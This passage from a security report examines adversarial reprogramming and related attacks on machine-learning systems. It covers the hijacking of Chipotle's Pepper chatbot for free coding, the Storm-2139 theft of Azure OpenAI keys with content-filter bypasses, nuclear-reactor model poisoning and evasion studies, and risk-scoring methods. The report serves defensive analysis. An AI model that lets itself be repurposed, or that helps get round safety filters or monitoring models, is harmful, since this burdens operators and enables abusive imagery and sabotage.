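The closest match to the theft that Elsayed and colleagues warned about in 2018 involves Pepper, a chatbot that has taken orders for the burrito chain Chipotle since 2020. Pepper attracted attention in March 2026 because it would also answer programming questions. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developer Maksim Soltan then worked out the protocol behind Pepper's chat function and used it to let other software query the chatbot without an API key, the code that normally identifies a paying customer. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and released the combination as ChipotlAI Max.

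The developers' software let a programmer work in an ordinary coding tool while Chipotle paid for the model. It turned each coding request into a valid message for Pepper and turned the reply into something the tool could use. These conversions correspond to the two outer steps of a reprogramming attack, but nobody had to compute a pattern of noise because Pepper could already write code and Chipotle's restrictions didn't prevent it.

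Gizmodo doesn't mention any customers who were unable to order food. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor it interviewed, said the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, though this is an opinion and not a measurement. Chipotle quickly changed its product to block the outside software. Unlike the Watsonville dealer's chatbot, Pepper apparently didn't have to go offline.

The project had 824 stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and dozens of people had copied the code. Those numbers measure interest, since starring a project sends no queries to Pepper. But people do have a motive for heavier use. Dezendorf attributed the project's popularity to the price of commercial coding tools, one of which starts at about $20 a month and costs more with heavy use. A coding tool can also send many long requests for one job, so regular users might cost an operator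 much more than pranksters do.

His project page explained how to do the same with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) also mentions IKEA and Nordstrom as targets. None of these accounts reports an outage at any of those companies.

The lawyers Gizmodo consulted doubted that using the chatbot broke the US law against computer hacking, because Pepper was free and open to the public. One compared it to taking too many free cheese samples. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in the public invitation to copy the scheme.

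### Stolen keys to Azure OpenAI

Other attackers have taken computing power by using somebody else's account. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that intruders were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the intruders had collected the keys from public websites, and that Microsoft sued ten people in December. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025) reports that Microsoft publicly named four alleged members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139, in February 2025. The security industry calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking".

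The lawsuit also alleges that the defendants got around technical safeguards. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*, they used the image generator DALL-E to make sexual images, including images of celebrities without their consent. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case says the group resold access to others and supplied instructions for making such images. Google may also have been affected. Microsoft's complaint says that one defendant had a version of the group's software for Google's cloud platform, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

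This is theft of capacity but not adversarial reprogramming. A stolen key changes which account is billed for a request but doesn't affect what the model does. The thieves wanted pictures from a picture generator, which is the model's original task. Bypassing a content filter makes the model produce pictures its operator forbids, but the task is still the same. Someone who sent an adversarial program through a stolen account would be carrying out two separate attacks.

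The owner of the key is most likely to lose service. Suppose a design company's account allows 1,000 images a day and a thief uses 900 of them. The company's own software gets 100 images and then only refusals, while the same model works normally for every other customer. When the company discovers the theft and cancels the key, its software stops working completely until someone installs a new key. The reports on Storm-2139 cover unauthorised access and harmful images but don't describe an outage of this kind, so they are good evidence of theft and only indirect evidence about availability.

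### The missing case

Some attacks on deployed classifiers have been recorded. A MITRE fact sheet mentions one on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million. The early list in the Adversarial Threat Matrix has 11 case studies, including evasion of a malware detector, poisoning of the file-scanning service VirusTotal and an attack on three machine translation services. None of the case study titles refers to reprogramming. ATLAS has grown a great deal since then, so the early list alone can't show whether any reprogramming attacks have been reported.

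The experiment by Tsai and colleagues on Clarifai's public content filters is still the closest thing to a real case, and they reported no disruption.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the lack of public reports. Attackers may have no use for the method, since a general chatbot will often do the work if asked in plain words, and a stolen API key gives access to a much better model than an old image classifier. Or some attackers may be using it undetected. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right, because neither unused nor undetected attacks produce reports.

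### Why the records cannot give a rate

A strict reprogramming attack is unusually easy to miss because other customers notice no change in the answers they get. The Chevrolet and Chipotle cases became public because the people involved posted about them for fun. Someone running a captcha-solving business on a stranger's photo service would have good reason to keep quiet, and an operator who found out might close the account without announcing it.

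Users notice when a service stops, so the lack of reports is better evidence against frequent large outages than against quiet repurposing. But users usually don't see the cause of an outage. An operator might describe an overload simply as heavy demand, and it might not know that adversarial programs caused the extra queries.

Even reported cases can be hard to find. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 622* describes a user manipulating the Chevrolet chatbot, but an automatic classifier labelled the incident as unintentional and filed it under lack of capability or robustness. *Incident 631*, on the DPD chatbot, is also labelled as unintentional and is filed under exposure to toxic content. A search of the database for incidents labelled as intentional would miss both. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. The AI-generated summary in its entry *DPD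 AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes the chatbot's behaviour to the update and treats the case as a malfunction.

Counting entries is also a poor way to count attacks. A single incident with eight reports covers all of the roughly 3,000 attempts on Fullpath's chatbots and the similar pranks at other dealerships. The database groups later cases with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" of the first. Variants, unlike other incidents, need no report from outside the database, so an ordinary entry depends on someone else choosing to publish a report.

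ATLAS is more selective. In 2025, Trend Micro, a security company that had contributed a case study, put the number of case studies since 2020 at 31. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies then helped to produce more than 20 new ones. The project also made submissions easier, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases. An increase in case studies may therefore reflect more attacks or just more reporting. Not every case study describes a hostile attack. One early example was an exercise in which Microsoft's security team tested an internal Azure service.

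To estimate how often attacks happen, an analyst would need to know how many systems were at risk and what share of attacks became public. If $N$ systems each suffer an average of $a$ attacks a year, and a fraction $d$ of the attacks gets reported, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N a d.$$

Ten reports in a year could mean that ten attacks occurred and all became public, or that 1,000 occurred and 1 percent became public. Nobody has published a good estimate of $d$, the fraction of reprogramming attacks that become public, so any total calculated from the reports would depend on a guess.

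The same problem affects a count of zero. If there have been $n$ attacks and each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming public, the probability of seeing no reports at all is

$$(1 - d)^n.$$

If each attack had a 1 percent chance $d$ of being publicized, 100 attacks would produce no reports 37 percent of the time, and 300 attacks would produce none 5 percent of the time. If $d$ were 50 percent, ten attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one report. Without knowing $d$, an analyst can't use the absence of reports to set an upper limit on the number of attacks.

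A provider's own logs would be a better starting point, since they include failed and unreported attempts along with normal traffic. Judging by Fullpath's figures, about 1 percent of attempts to divert its chatbot succeeded. But those figures come from a single weekend when the chatbot was famous, and from people who mostly wanted a funny screenshot, so that rate might not apply to a patient attacker at a more typical time.

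## Threat assessments and tests for nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have to plan for attacks before there is a record of incidents. Researchers led by Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy, imagined attacks on future reactors and tried some of them on simulators. Their reports from 2021 to 2023 repeatedly name adversarial reprogramming as a threat but list no test in which a model received a new task. They contain better evidence about attacks that use false data, and they explain how an attacker could stop a plant from producing electricity without damaging it.

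Nuclear security organisations made little use of AI when Eggers and Sample (2020) reviewed its weaknesses in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*. The later reports concern new reactor designs that would depend on AI much more. These reactors might run without operators for a set period, or with operators at another site. Machine learning models would detect faults, predict what the plant will do next, and recommend or carry out a response. Engineers call these models digital twins because each imitates part of the plant.

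### The assessment method

In the 2021 use cases, Spirito and colleagues list a system's processes, components and functions and mark possible targets. They then assess each target in three phases, first looking for ways to subvert it, then working out what skills, money and access an attacker would need, and finally choosing security controls and a response.

In one example, an attacker wants to stop a plant from producing reliable power. The attacker distorts the data that the control rod system sends to the autonomous system, which then shuts the reactor down. Analysts would check which digital systems handle the data and whether any weakness makes the distortion feasible. They would then consider whether the attacker could find that weakness, obtain the necessary tools, get into the system and control the data. Finally, they would compare the plant's protections with the attacker's ability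 to avoid them.

For the second phase, Spirito and colleagues sort attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest tier rely on other people's tools. The highest tier consists of states that can combine cyberattacks with military and intelligence operations and may invest more than $1 billion. The method helps analysts organise their judgements, but it doesn't produce a probability of attack or an estimate of lost electricity.

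### The camera and the thief

The use case on machine learning covers six attacks: poisoning, trojans, backdoors, evasion, inference (extracting information about a model) and adversarial reprogramming. A table sorts them by stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal (espionage, sabotage or fraud). Adversarial reprogramming appears under sabotage during operation, next to evasion that makes a model miss something. Spirito and colleagues took the table from an article on the website Towards Data Science, so the classification isn't a finding about reactors. It also doesn't account for the theft of computing power.

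In this attack scenario, a thief hired to steal nuclear material from a remote plant with no staff on site manipulates the video from a surveillance camera pointed at the lock that protects the material. The thief has already used an evasion attack to get past an access system that checks faces.

Spirito and colleagues list three ways to keep the camera system from raising an alarm. An attacker who knows the model could calculate which changes to the video would most affect the model's output. An attacker who can see the model's confidence scores could adjust the video to shift them. Or an attacker could manipulate the video until the model makes the desired decision, such as not raising an alert. All three are standard ways to find an evasion attack, and none involves an adversarial task or a label mapping.

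The camera system would keep running during the theft. If the manipulation hid the thief throughout, the plant's owner would lose the one function the camera was there for, and nobody on site would notice. Spirito and colleagues don't estimate how long or how reliably an attacker could keep the thief hidden.

They take five kinds of defence from a survey on deep reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. They match adversarial training to poisoning and backdoors, noise during learning to inference attacks, and the detection of hostile inputs to trojans and possibly evasion. They are unsure where the other two, defensive distillation and game theory, would help. They don't match any of the five to reprogramming. An appendix lists 22 published techniques and the attacks each one counters, but it doesn't mention reprogramming either. The nearest entries are three techniques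 against "generic adversarial attacks".

### What the research teams built

Spirito and colleagues hoped to test the feasibility of all six attacks the following year. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* that they gave the six scenarios to two teams, one at the Georgia Institute of Technology and one at Idaho State University, and that each team successfully attacked a machine learning system. This doesn't mean that the teams built all six attacks.

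The experimental chapters cover digital-twin attacks, inference, trojans, evasion, flipped training labels and a testbed with real control hardware. No chapter, table or figure is about a reprogramming experiment. None of the report's eight fictional stories about how an attacker might use the techniques involves reprogramming either. The attack on the camera therefore seems not to have been tried.

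The evasion experiments are the most relevant to reprogramming. The researchers altered pictures of digits, animals and aircraft so that a model gave a wrong label of their choice, then did the same with data from a reactor simulator. In one example, changing the data by 1 percent was enough to make a model classify it as normal operation. An attacker could use this method to stop a fault detector from reporting a fault, but the detector would not be doing a new task.

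Undergraduates did most of the technical work and wrote most of the stories. According to the report's introduction, many of the events in the stories may not be very likely to succeed and are meant as starting points. A companion guide, *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023), continues the work on inference, trojans, evasion and poisoning and adds large language models, but has no chapter on reprogramming.

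### A simulated reactor with three models

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) contains the only detailed reactor test in the series that is labeled adversarial reprogramming. The test compares hand-tuned models with models that software selected and tuned automatically (AutoML). Yockey (2023) also presented this comparison in a symposium talk, *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning*.

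The testbed simulated a pressurised water reactor. In this type of reactor, hot water from the core passes through a steam generator, where its heat turns a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. One computer ran the simulation and exchanged data with an industrial controller. The testbed also had an autonomous control system, a database of training data and a separate system for the attacks.

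The control system had three kinds of model. The first looked for malfunctions in 70 variables from across the plant. Its hand-tuned version was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 70 values into 8 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. A network that has learned from normal operation reconstructs normal data well and unusual data badly. The measure of failure is the average squared error

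$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - O_i)^2,$$

where $O_i$ is the original value of a variable, $R_i$ is its reconstruction and $n$ is 70. The model treats data with an error above a set threshold as a malfunction. It flagged 1.744 percent of a data set in which 1.712 percent came from a simulated valve fault.

The second model classified whether a steam generator was running steadily or changing power, with an accuracy of 98.3 to 99.98 percent on live data. The third predicted the generator's inputs and outputs, including total water flow. The design also included a fourth model to choose a strategy, but the researchers left it out because they could infer the control action from the other three. Much of what Spirito and Lamb write about the plant's response to a bad forecast is therefore based on reasoning rather than measurements.

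The researchers attacked the training data, the live data and the models. They count 18 attacks, one for each combination of three kinds of attack, three models and two ways of tuning the models. They assumed the attacker had advantages that few real attackers would start with. The attacker was an outside contractor who fully understood the control system and had physical access to the internal network while the reactor was shut down for maintenance.

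### One false variable in the training data

The researchers attacked the training data by replacing the recorded feedwater flow with its highest value throughout, which imitated a large leak of coolant. The models were then retrained on the false records. The malfunction detector and the classifier hardly changed, but the forecasts became much less accurate. The table shows the forecasts' mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual values.

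| Data | Hand-tuned, before | Hand-tuned, after | AutoML, before | AutoML, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0600 | 0.141 | 0.0116 | 0.0974 |
| Live, steady power | 0.2023 | not given | 0.0166 | 3.2476 |
| Live, changing power | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | 0.0138 | 7.1770 |

The value of 0.141 follows from a difference that Spirito and Lamb report. On live data with changing power, the attack multiplied the error by about 25 for the hand-tuned model and by 520 for AutoML. The AutoML ratio is so high partly because its forecasts had been very accurate before the attack. Afterward, its error was only 43 percent larger than that of the hand-tuned model.

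The two models also erred in opposite directions. The hand-tuned one predicted too little flow, so the control system might have added water until the steam generator overfilled. The AutoML model predicted about 210 kilograms a second too much, so the system might have supplied too little water and let the generator run dry. Either error could have led to an emergency shutdown, known as a trip or scram. The malfunction detector would not have warned anyone, because it still classified the plant as normal.

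In the attack on live data, the researchers sent the control system false readings of a feedwater valve's position. Spirito and Lamb write that this demonstrated the ability to trip the reactor during steady operation, but their risk evaluation says only that such an attack could potentially do so. They give no error figures for this attack or for the attacks on the models, so the published forecasting errors cover only two of the 18 attacks.

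### How the risk matrices treat a shutdown

Spirito and Lamb rated the attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact, each low, medium or high. They based likelihood on how complex an attack was and how much inside knowledge it required, and impact on how much it changed the model's accuracy.

| Target | Likelihood | Hand-tuned models | AutoML models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | High | High risk | High risk |
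| Training data | Medium | High risk | Below high risk |
| The model itself | Low | Below high risk | Below high risk |

The report's text and captions differ on which grid belongs to which kind of model, and the table follows the text. The ratings are qualitative and cover a few simple attacks in one simulator. That is too little evidence to support the claim in the report's introduction that the tests prove neither approach is inherently more secure.

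In the report, the training-data attack has a lower rating for AutoML than for the hand-tuned models. By the report's definition of impact, the AutoML rating should have been at least as high, because the AutoML forecasts ended up with larger errors. Spirito and Lamb explain that with AutoML, safety systems tripped the reactor before serious damage could occur. This explanation is based on damage rather than forecast accuracy, and it treats the shutdown as a reason for a lower rating. An assessment of availability would have to treat it as a reason for a higher rating, because the shutdown itself harms anyone who depends on the plant's electricity.

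None of the grids includes adversarial reprogramming. The ratings for live data can't substitute for a rating of it, because they depend on how easily an attacker could insert false readings, and making a model perform a new task would require much more than that.

### What the 2023 report calls reprogramming

Spirito and Lamb use the term "reprogramming" in two ways. In one chapter, they define it as making models perform tasks they weren't designed for, but then include changes to the model's parameters, interference with its messages, and inputs that cause wrong predictions. In the next chapter, they use the strict definition, in which the weights are unchanged and the task is new. But in the three scenarios that follow, the attacker wants a wrong answer on the original task, and skews a maintenance forecast, distorts a simulation or hides an anomaly.

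The chapter also includes short example code that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the inputs of a maintenance model. The code doesn't search for a pattern that works, and it has no attacker's data or label mapping. It isn't a good example of evasion either, because an evasion attacker would choose the noise to mislead the model. Spirito and Lamb call the code notional and report no results from it.

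| Example | Are the weights unchanged? | Is there a new task? | Better name |
|---|---|---|---|
| False training data, 2023 | No, the model retrains | No | Poisoning |
| False live data, 2023 | Yes | No | False data injection |
| Attack on the model, 2023 | No | No | Model tampering |
| Random noise in the example code, 2023 | Yes | No | Noise |
| Surveillance camera, 2021 | Yes | No | Evasion |

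Given the false valve reading, the malfunction detector can be working correctly when it reports a fault, because the data it receives describe one. A more robust model wouldn't help, but an independent measurement of the valve's position would.

The reactor models would also be poor targets for strict reprogramming. The hand-tuned classifier was linear, which rules out nearly all new tasks. The hand-tuned forecaster used quarter-second windows with a reading every 50 milliseconds, so each window held five readings of seven variables. Those 35 numbers are a tiny fraction of what the 2018 digit program could adjust. A surveillance camera's model would accept far more adjustable values, but making it read digits would not help a thief.

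Theft of computing power is also an unlikely motive. These models have no public query interface, and an attacker who could get into a reactor's control network would gain more from other uses of that access than from running a classifier for free.

Later work moved further from the strict sense of reprogramming. *Analysis of Control System Variants Advanced Sensors and instrumentation Machine Learning Applications* (Spirito, 2024) describes work on attacks against hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training) and on a defence that uses digital twins. An attacker who changes hyperparameters changes the model or how it learns.

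### A false failure and a safe shutdown

In the main example in the 2023 chapter on reprogramming, an attacker manipulates the model that controls the reactor so that it mistakes normal data for signs of a fault. The model might then shut systems down unnecessarily or mismanage the cooling. Its task is still to recognise faults, so the attack is evasion if it changes only the inputs, or tampering if it changes the model, rather than reprogramming.

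Mismanaged cooling could be dangerous, but Spirito and Lamb write, in discussing the training-data attack, that pressure relief valves and emergency water injection would compensate for the control system's mistakes. An attacker would also have to attack those safety systems to cause a serious cooling problem, in which steam forms an insulating layer on the fuel. A second steam generator might make up for the faulty one and let the plant keep running.

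They think the most plausible outcome, and the best case, is that the operators shut the reactor down and investigate. This would thwart an attacker who wanted to cause an accident, but one who wanted a power cut would succeed even though the safety arrangements had worked as intended. The relief valves and water injection protect people and equipment, but only spare capacity, such as the second steam generator or another power station, keeps the electricity flowing.

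The 2021 use cases include a clearer example that doesn't require attacking a control model. In it, a small reactor powers a fictional military base, and a network of sensors monitors the plant. The base's rules require operators to put the reactor into a safe mode if more than five anomalies are detected in an hour. The reactor then runs at low power and can't respond to changes in demand until an outside team has inspected it and the authorities have approved its return to normal operation. Spirito and colleagues point out that an attacker could trigger false alarms to cut the base's power during a larger operation, since backup generators may take time to start. Repeated alarms could also make the operators distrust their instruments and increase maintenance costs.

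Making it harder to trigger a shutdown would reduce false alarms but could let a real fault continue. Suppose a detector checks the plant every 100 seconds, or 864 times a day. It raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks and misses 1 percent of real faults. The table compares four shutdown rules, assuming the detectors make mistakes independently.

| Rule for shutting down | Average time between false shutdowns | Real faults missed |
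|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | 12 days | 1% |
| Either of two detectors raises an alarm | 6 days | 0.01% |
| Both of two detectors raise an alarm | 317 years | 2% |
| At least two of three detectors raise an alarm | 106 years | 0.03% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that requiring two votes out of three can improve both safety and availability over a single detector. This benefit depends on the detectors being independent. If all three read the same valve sensor, an attacker who falsifies that sensor can cause a shutdown as easily as with one detector. Three copies of the same model could also share a weakness that an attacker can exploit with one altered input.

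A plant may stay out of service long after the first false alarm. In another of the 2021 use cases, Spirito and colleagues warn that compromised algorithms could cause a loss of confidence across the whole plant, because engineers would need considerable time to sort them out. The operators themselves would then be withdrawing the service, and the length of the outage would depend on how quickly they could prove the system trustworthy again.

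### Countermeasures for plants

For the military reactor, Spirito and colleagues recommend collecting sensor data with at least three separately sourced devices, so that corrupted software in one can't spread to the others. This would provide some of the independence that a voting rule needs. They also recommend links that physically restrict data to one direction, and requiring two people to carry out all maintenance together. These measures don't depend on recognising a particular attack on machine learning, so they could also help against strict reprogramming by keeping attackers away from the model's inputs.

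The final chapter of the 2023 report has separate advice on inference, trojan and adversarial attacks, but not on reprogramming. In earlier chapters, Spirito and Lamb do recommend defences against it: authenticating all messages, even those from internal systems, watching for unusual instructions, making models robust to hostile inputs, adding redundant safety checks and comparing outputs with plausible results.

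Authentication is useful because an attacker needs a way to insert inputs, though it doesn't help if the attacker controls a genuine sensor. The advice on robustness is weaker. It includes adversarial training, which gave no clear protection in the 2018 experiments. Comparing outputs with plausible results is more promising in a power plant than on a photo service, because physical quantities constrain one another. If a model's forecast of the water flow is wrong by 210 kilograms a second, comparing it with the measured flow should reveal the error, unless the attacker has also falsified the measurement.

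In the companion guide, Spirito and colleagues mainly advise developers to check data for anomalies before training, keep earlier versions of models, retrain regularly and monitor the weights. Checking for anomalies might well have stopped the attack on the testbed's training data. The reactor's power in those records repeatedly fell to 70 percent and rose again, so a constant feedwater flow should have looked suspicious.

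Saved earlier versions of the model would help a plant recover from poisoning or tampering, and could shorten the shutdown while engineers investigate. Strict reprogramming does not change the weights, so monitoring them would not reveal it, and an earlier version might respond to the same adversarial program. Operators would have to look for this attack in the model's inputs and outputs.

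## How risk assessments classify, rate and control the attack

The nuclear researchers wrote their own scenarios, but a company that runs an ordinary classifier is more likely to start from a published catalogue of threats. Two Microsoft documents from 2019 mention reprogramming specifically but treat it differently from each other, and other catalogues mostly cover it under broader entries. Two methods that turn such catalogues into numerical ratings omit it, so an assessor who uses them has to add the attack and the other events that must happen before users lose the service.

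### Where the catalogues put reprogramming

Siva Kumar and colleagues list reprogramming as one of 11 intentional attacks and mark it as a threat to integrity and availability. They give no argument for the availability label. Microsoft used their catalogue to change how its engineers assess machine learning systems before release.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), the guidance that accompanies the catalogue, defines reprogramming in nearly the same words but treats it as abuse by a customer. In its example, weak access controls on a face-recognition service let outsiders build it into a harmful app, such as a deepfake generator. The guidance favors disabling the offender's account over opening a security incident, yet it rates the attack's severity "Important to Critical" without explaining what would make a case critical.

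Marshall and colleagues compare denial of service with several other attacks, including random misclassification, floods of false alarms and the poisoning of a whole dataset, but not with reprogramming. Siva Kumar worked on both documents, so the difference may come from their purposes. The catalogue sorts attacks by the security property they could affect, while the guidance is for engineers who must decide what to do. The guidance's advice on reprogramming doesn't concern outages.

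MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about attacks, offers a set of labels based on the Microsoft catalogue. A security team that applies the reprogramming label to an incident is using Microsoft's category, so the label isn't independent evidence about what the attack can do.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes 78 risks for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. McGraw and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information, and by whether the target is the training data, the inputs or the model. Reprogramming would fit under input manipulation. They regard manipulation as an attack on operational integrity and extraction as an attack on confidentiality, which leaves no class for attacks on availability. Some of the 78 risks do concern availability,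 such as data arriving too fast for a system that learns during use.

Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, combine integrity and availability into one category and separate malfunction from exhausted resources. This avoids the argument over labels and roughly matches the difference between a loss of function and a loss of capacity. The machine learning attacks they link to exhausted resources are sponge attacks and some kinds of poisoning. A flood of queries that each need a normal amount of computation would probably count as a conventional threat in their scheme.

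Newer catalogues often describe an attack's effect on the service, whatever the queries contain. MITRE's ATLAS lists techniques for denial of AI service and for cost harvesting, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. An assessor could record an overload or an inflated bill under these headings whether or not the queries contained an adversarial program.

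| Catalogue | Closest entry | Property or harm | Is loss of service argued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Reprogramming | Integrity and availability | No, only asserted |
| Marshall and colleagues | Reprogramming | Abuse | No |
| McGraw and colleagues | Input manipulation | Operational integrity | No |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Energy-latency attack | Availability | Yes, for costly inputs |
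| MITRE ATLAS | Denial of AI service, cost harvesting | Service and budget | Yes, for hostile use in general |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Unbounded consumption | Service and budget | Yes, for excessive use in general |

### Attack graphs with expert weights

An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an attacker could take and the conditions each step requires. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, an open-source program that generates these graphs for computer networks. The assessor describes which machines can reach each other, where the training data are and who can query the model. MulVAL then finds the paths that lead to the attacker's goal.

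The extension draws on a review of 21 attack techniques, none of which is reprogramming. Bitton and colleagues recognise two ways to deny service through a model: causing so many wrong predictions that the model becomes useless, and sending inputs that take a long time to process. Strict reprogramming does not affect other users in either way.

Eight experts weighted the features of an attack by comparing them in pairs. For example, they judged which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. The experts considered the deployed model file the hardest thing to reach, and they rated denial of service as less severe than tampering or disclosure. Some of the highest severity scores went to attacks that need little more than queries, an advantage that black-box reprogramming would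 share.

The risk at any point $a$ in the graph is

$$\text{Risk}(a) = I_a \cdot LH(a),$$

where $I_a$ is the impact and $LH(a)$ the likelihood that the attacker gets there. Exploiting an ordinary software flaw has a likelihood of 0.71 if it is easy, 0.61 if it is of medium difficulty and 0.35 if it is hard. When an attacker needs several steps, the method multiplies their likelihoods. When either of two paths is enough, the combined likelihood is $p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2$.

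Attacks on machine learning use the same three numbers, according to how well the attack performs. The published equation gives the best-performing attacks the lowest likelihood, which must be a mistake, because the worked example does the opposite. In that example, an evasion attack with medium performance has a likelihood of 0.61 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of 0.20. A poisoning attack has twice the impact, but the attacker must first break into a web server and then a database:

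$$0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \times 0.66 = 0.10.$$

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the defender should deal with evasion first. The impact values are cruder than the experts' weights. Tampering alone counts as 0.33 and tampering combined with denial of service counts as 0.66, so denial of service adds as much as tampering does, although the experts thought it less severe.

An assessor could add reprogramming as a further path, with a likelihood of 0.61 and an impact of 0.33 for denial of service. The risk would again be 0.20, but this assumes that every successful reprogramming denies service to others. The method assigns a likelihood of 1 to any condition that isn't a vulnerability, so it would treat a nearly full server as certain. If the assessor instead gives overload a 5 percent chance, the risk falls from 0.20 to 0.01.

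The experts agreed strongly (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong), but their shared view of the attacks could still be wrong. Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simplified, fictional network and didn't compare the ratings with the frequency or cost of real attacks.

### The FRAME method

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a newer method that uses more information about the particular system. It is designed for owners who know their system well but aren't experts in attacks on machine learning. The owner chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire. Its 33 general questions cover how the system works, what the attacker can reach and how much various kinds of harm would matter. The method combines the answers with a list of what each attack requires and a dataset of success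 rates from published research.

The feasibility of an attack is the product of the scores for everything it requires, so a single missing requirement can rule it out. Shapira and colleagues then use logarithms to rescale feasibility to a range from 0 to 1, separately for attacks through digital inputs and through physical objects. For each mode $m$, they multiply the rescaled feasibility $\hat{F}_m$ by the success rate $R_m$. The overall likelihood and final score are

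$$L = 1 - (1 - \hat{F}_d R_d)(1 - \hat{F}_p R_p), \qquad S = \min(10\,L\,I,\ 10),$$

where $d$ stands for digital, $p$ for physical and $I$ for impact. An attack with a digital feasibility of 0.7 and a success rate of 0.6, and physical values of 0.1 and 0.3, has a likelihood of 0.44.

The published formula for impact is

$$I = \prod_i (1 - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of each kind of harm the attack causes. This makes the impact smaller as the harm gets worse, contrary to the explanation in the text. The formula probably lacks a "1 −" in front of the product. With a single harm of severity 0.8, the attack in the example scores 0.9 by the published formula and 3.5 by the corrected one.

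Reprogramming isn't on FRAME's list of attacks. The nearest availability entries are resource-latency attacks, which make the model use unusual amounts of time or energy on particular inputs, whereas a reprogramming query usually takes the same time and energy as any other. Only 4 percent of the dataset's records concern attacks on availability. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the records from papers, and their manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

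FRAME was tested on six systems, including an e-mail malware filter and a system that ranks product reviews. The systems' owners agreed with its main priorities, and three experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. The experts saw FRAME's rankings of the attacks before judging them, which may have influenced their opinions. A stricter test would have the experts rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's rankings, or would compare its scores with later incidents.

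For the review system, FRAME scored an evasion attack at 5.98 and the highest-ranked slowdown attack at 2.85. The owners considered slowdowns less serious because users or administrators would notice and fix them quickly. That reasoning holds only if there is time to fix them, which not every system allows.

The experts also recommended a question about query volume, because monitoring could make it harder to carry out attacks that need many queries. For reprogramming, the answer would also help estimate the load on a shared server.

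Shapira and colleagues also showed how FRAME could account for a defence. When adversarial retraining cut the success rate of evasion to 30 percent, they multiplied the old score of 5.98 by 0.3 and got 1.80. But the old score already included a success rate, so they counted success twice. If the original rate had been 60 percent, replacing it with 30 percent would have halved the score to 2.99. They left the slowdown scores unchanged because retraining doesn't address those attacks. The 2018 experiments give no reason to expect retraining to stop reprogramming either.

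### A worked entry for a photo-labelling service

An assessor can write an entry for reprogramming in the usual terms of information security, since neither method has one to copy. Kawamoto and colleagues define an asset as anything of value that needs protection, a vulnerability as a weakness in it, a threat as a potential cause of harm, and a control as a measure against the risk. The entry below is for the photo-labelling service from the earlier queue example, which can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. Its ratings are illustrative.

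| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Timely, correct labels for paying customers |
| Threat | A customer who repurposes the model for cheap computing |
| Vulnerability | A large nonlinear model that accepts any valid picture |
| Access | An ordinary account that returns confidence scores |
| Routes to an outage | Shared capacity, or a decision by the operator |
| Likelihood of repurposing | Medium |
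| Likelihood of an outage afterwards | Low |
| Impact of an outage | Medium, since most customers can wait a few hours |
| Existing controls | Five requests a second per account, and staff who can close accounts |
| Remaining risk | Low for availability, medium for theft of computing power |

The entry leaves out three other possible routes to an outage because the service has no camera that several customers share, stores nothing from one session for use in another, and has no automatic safeguard that can suspend it. If the provider added a memory or an automatic shutdown, someone would need to revise the entry. Kawamoto and colleagues recommend repeating a risk assessment periodically throughout a system's life.

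Rough numbers make the ratings easier to dispute. If $p$ is the chance that somebody repurposes the service during a year, $r_k$ the chance that this leads to an outage by route $k$, and $h_k$ the length of the outage, the expected loss is

$$H = p \sum_k r_k h_k.$$

With an invented value of 30 percent for $p$, the two routes compare as follows.

| Route | Chance once someone repurposes the model | Length of outage | Expected loss in a year |
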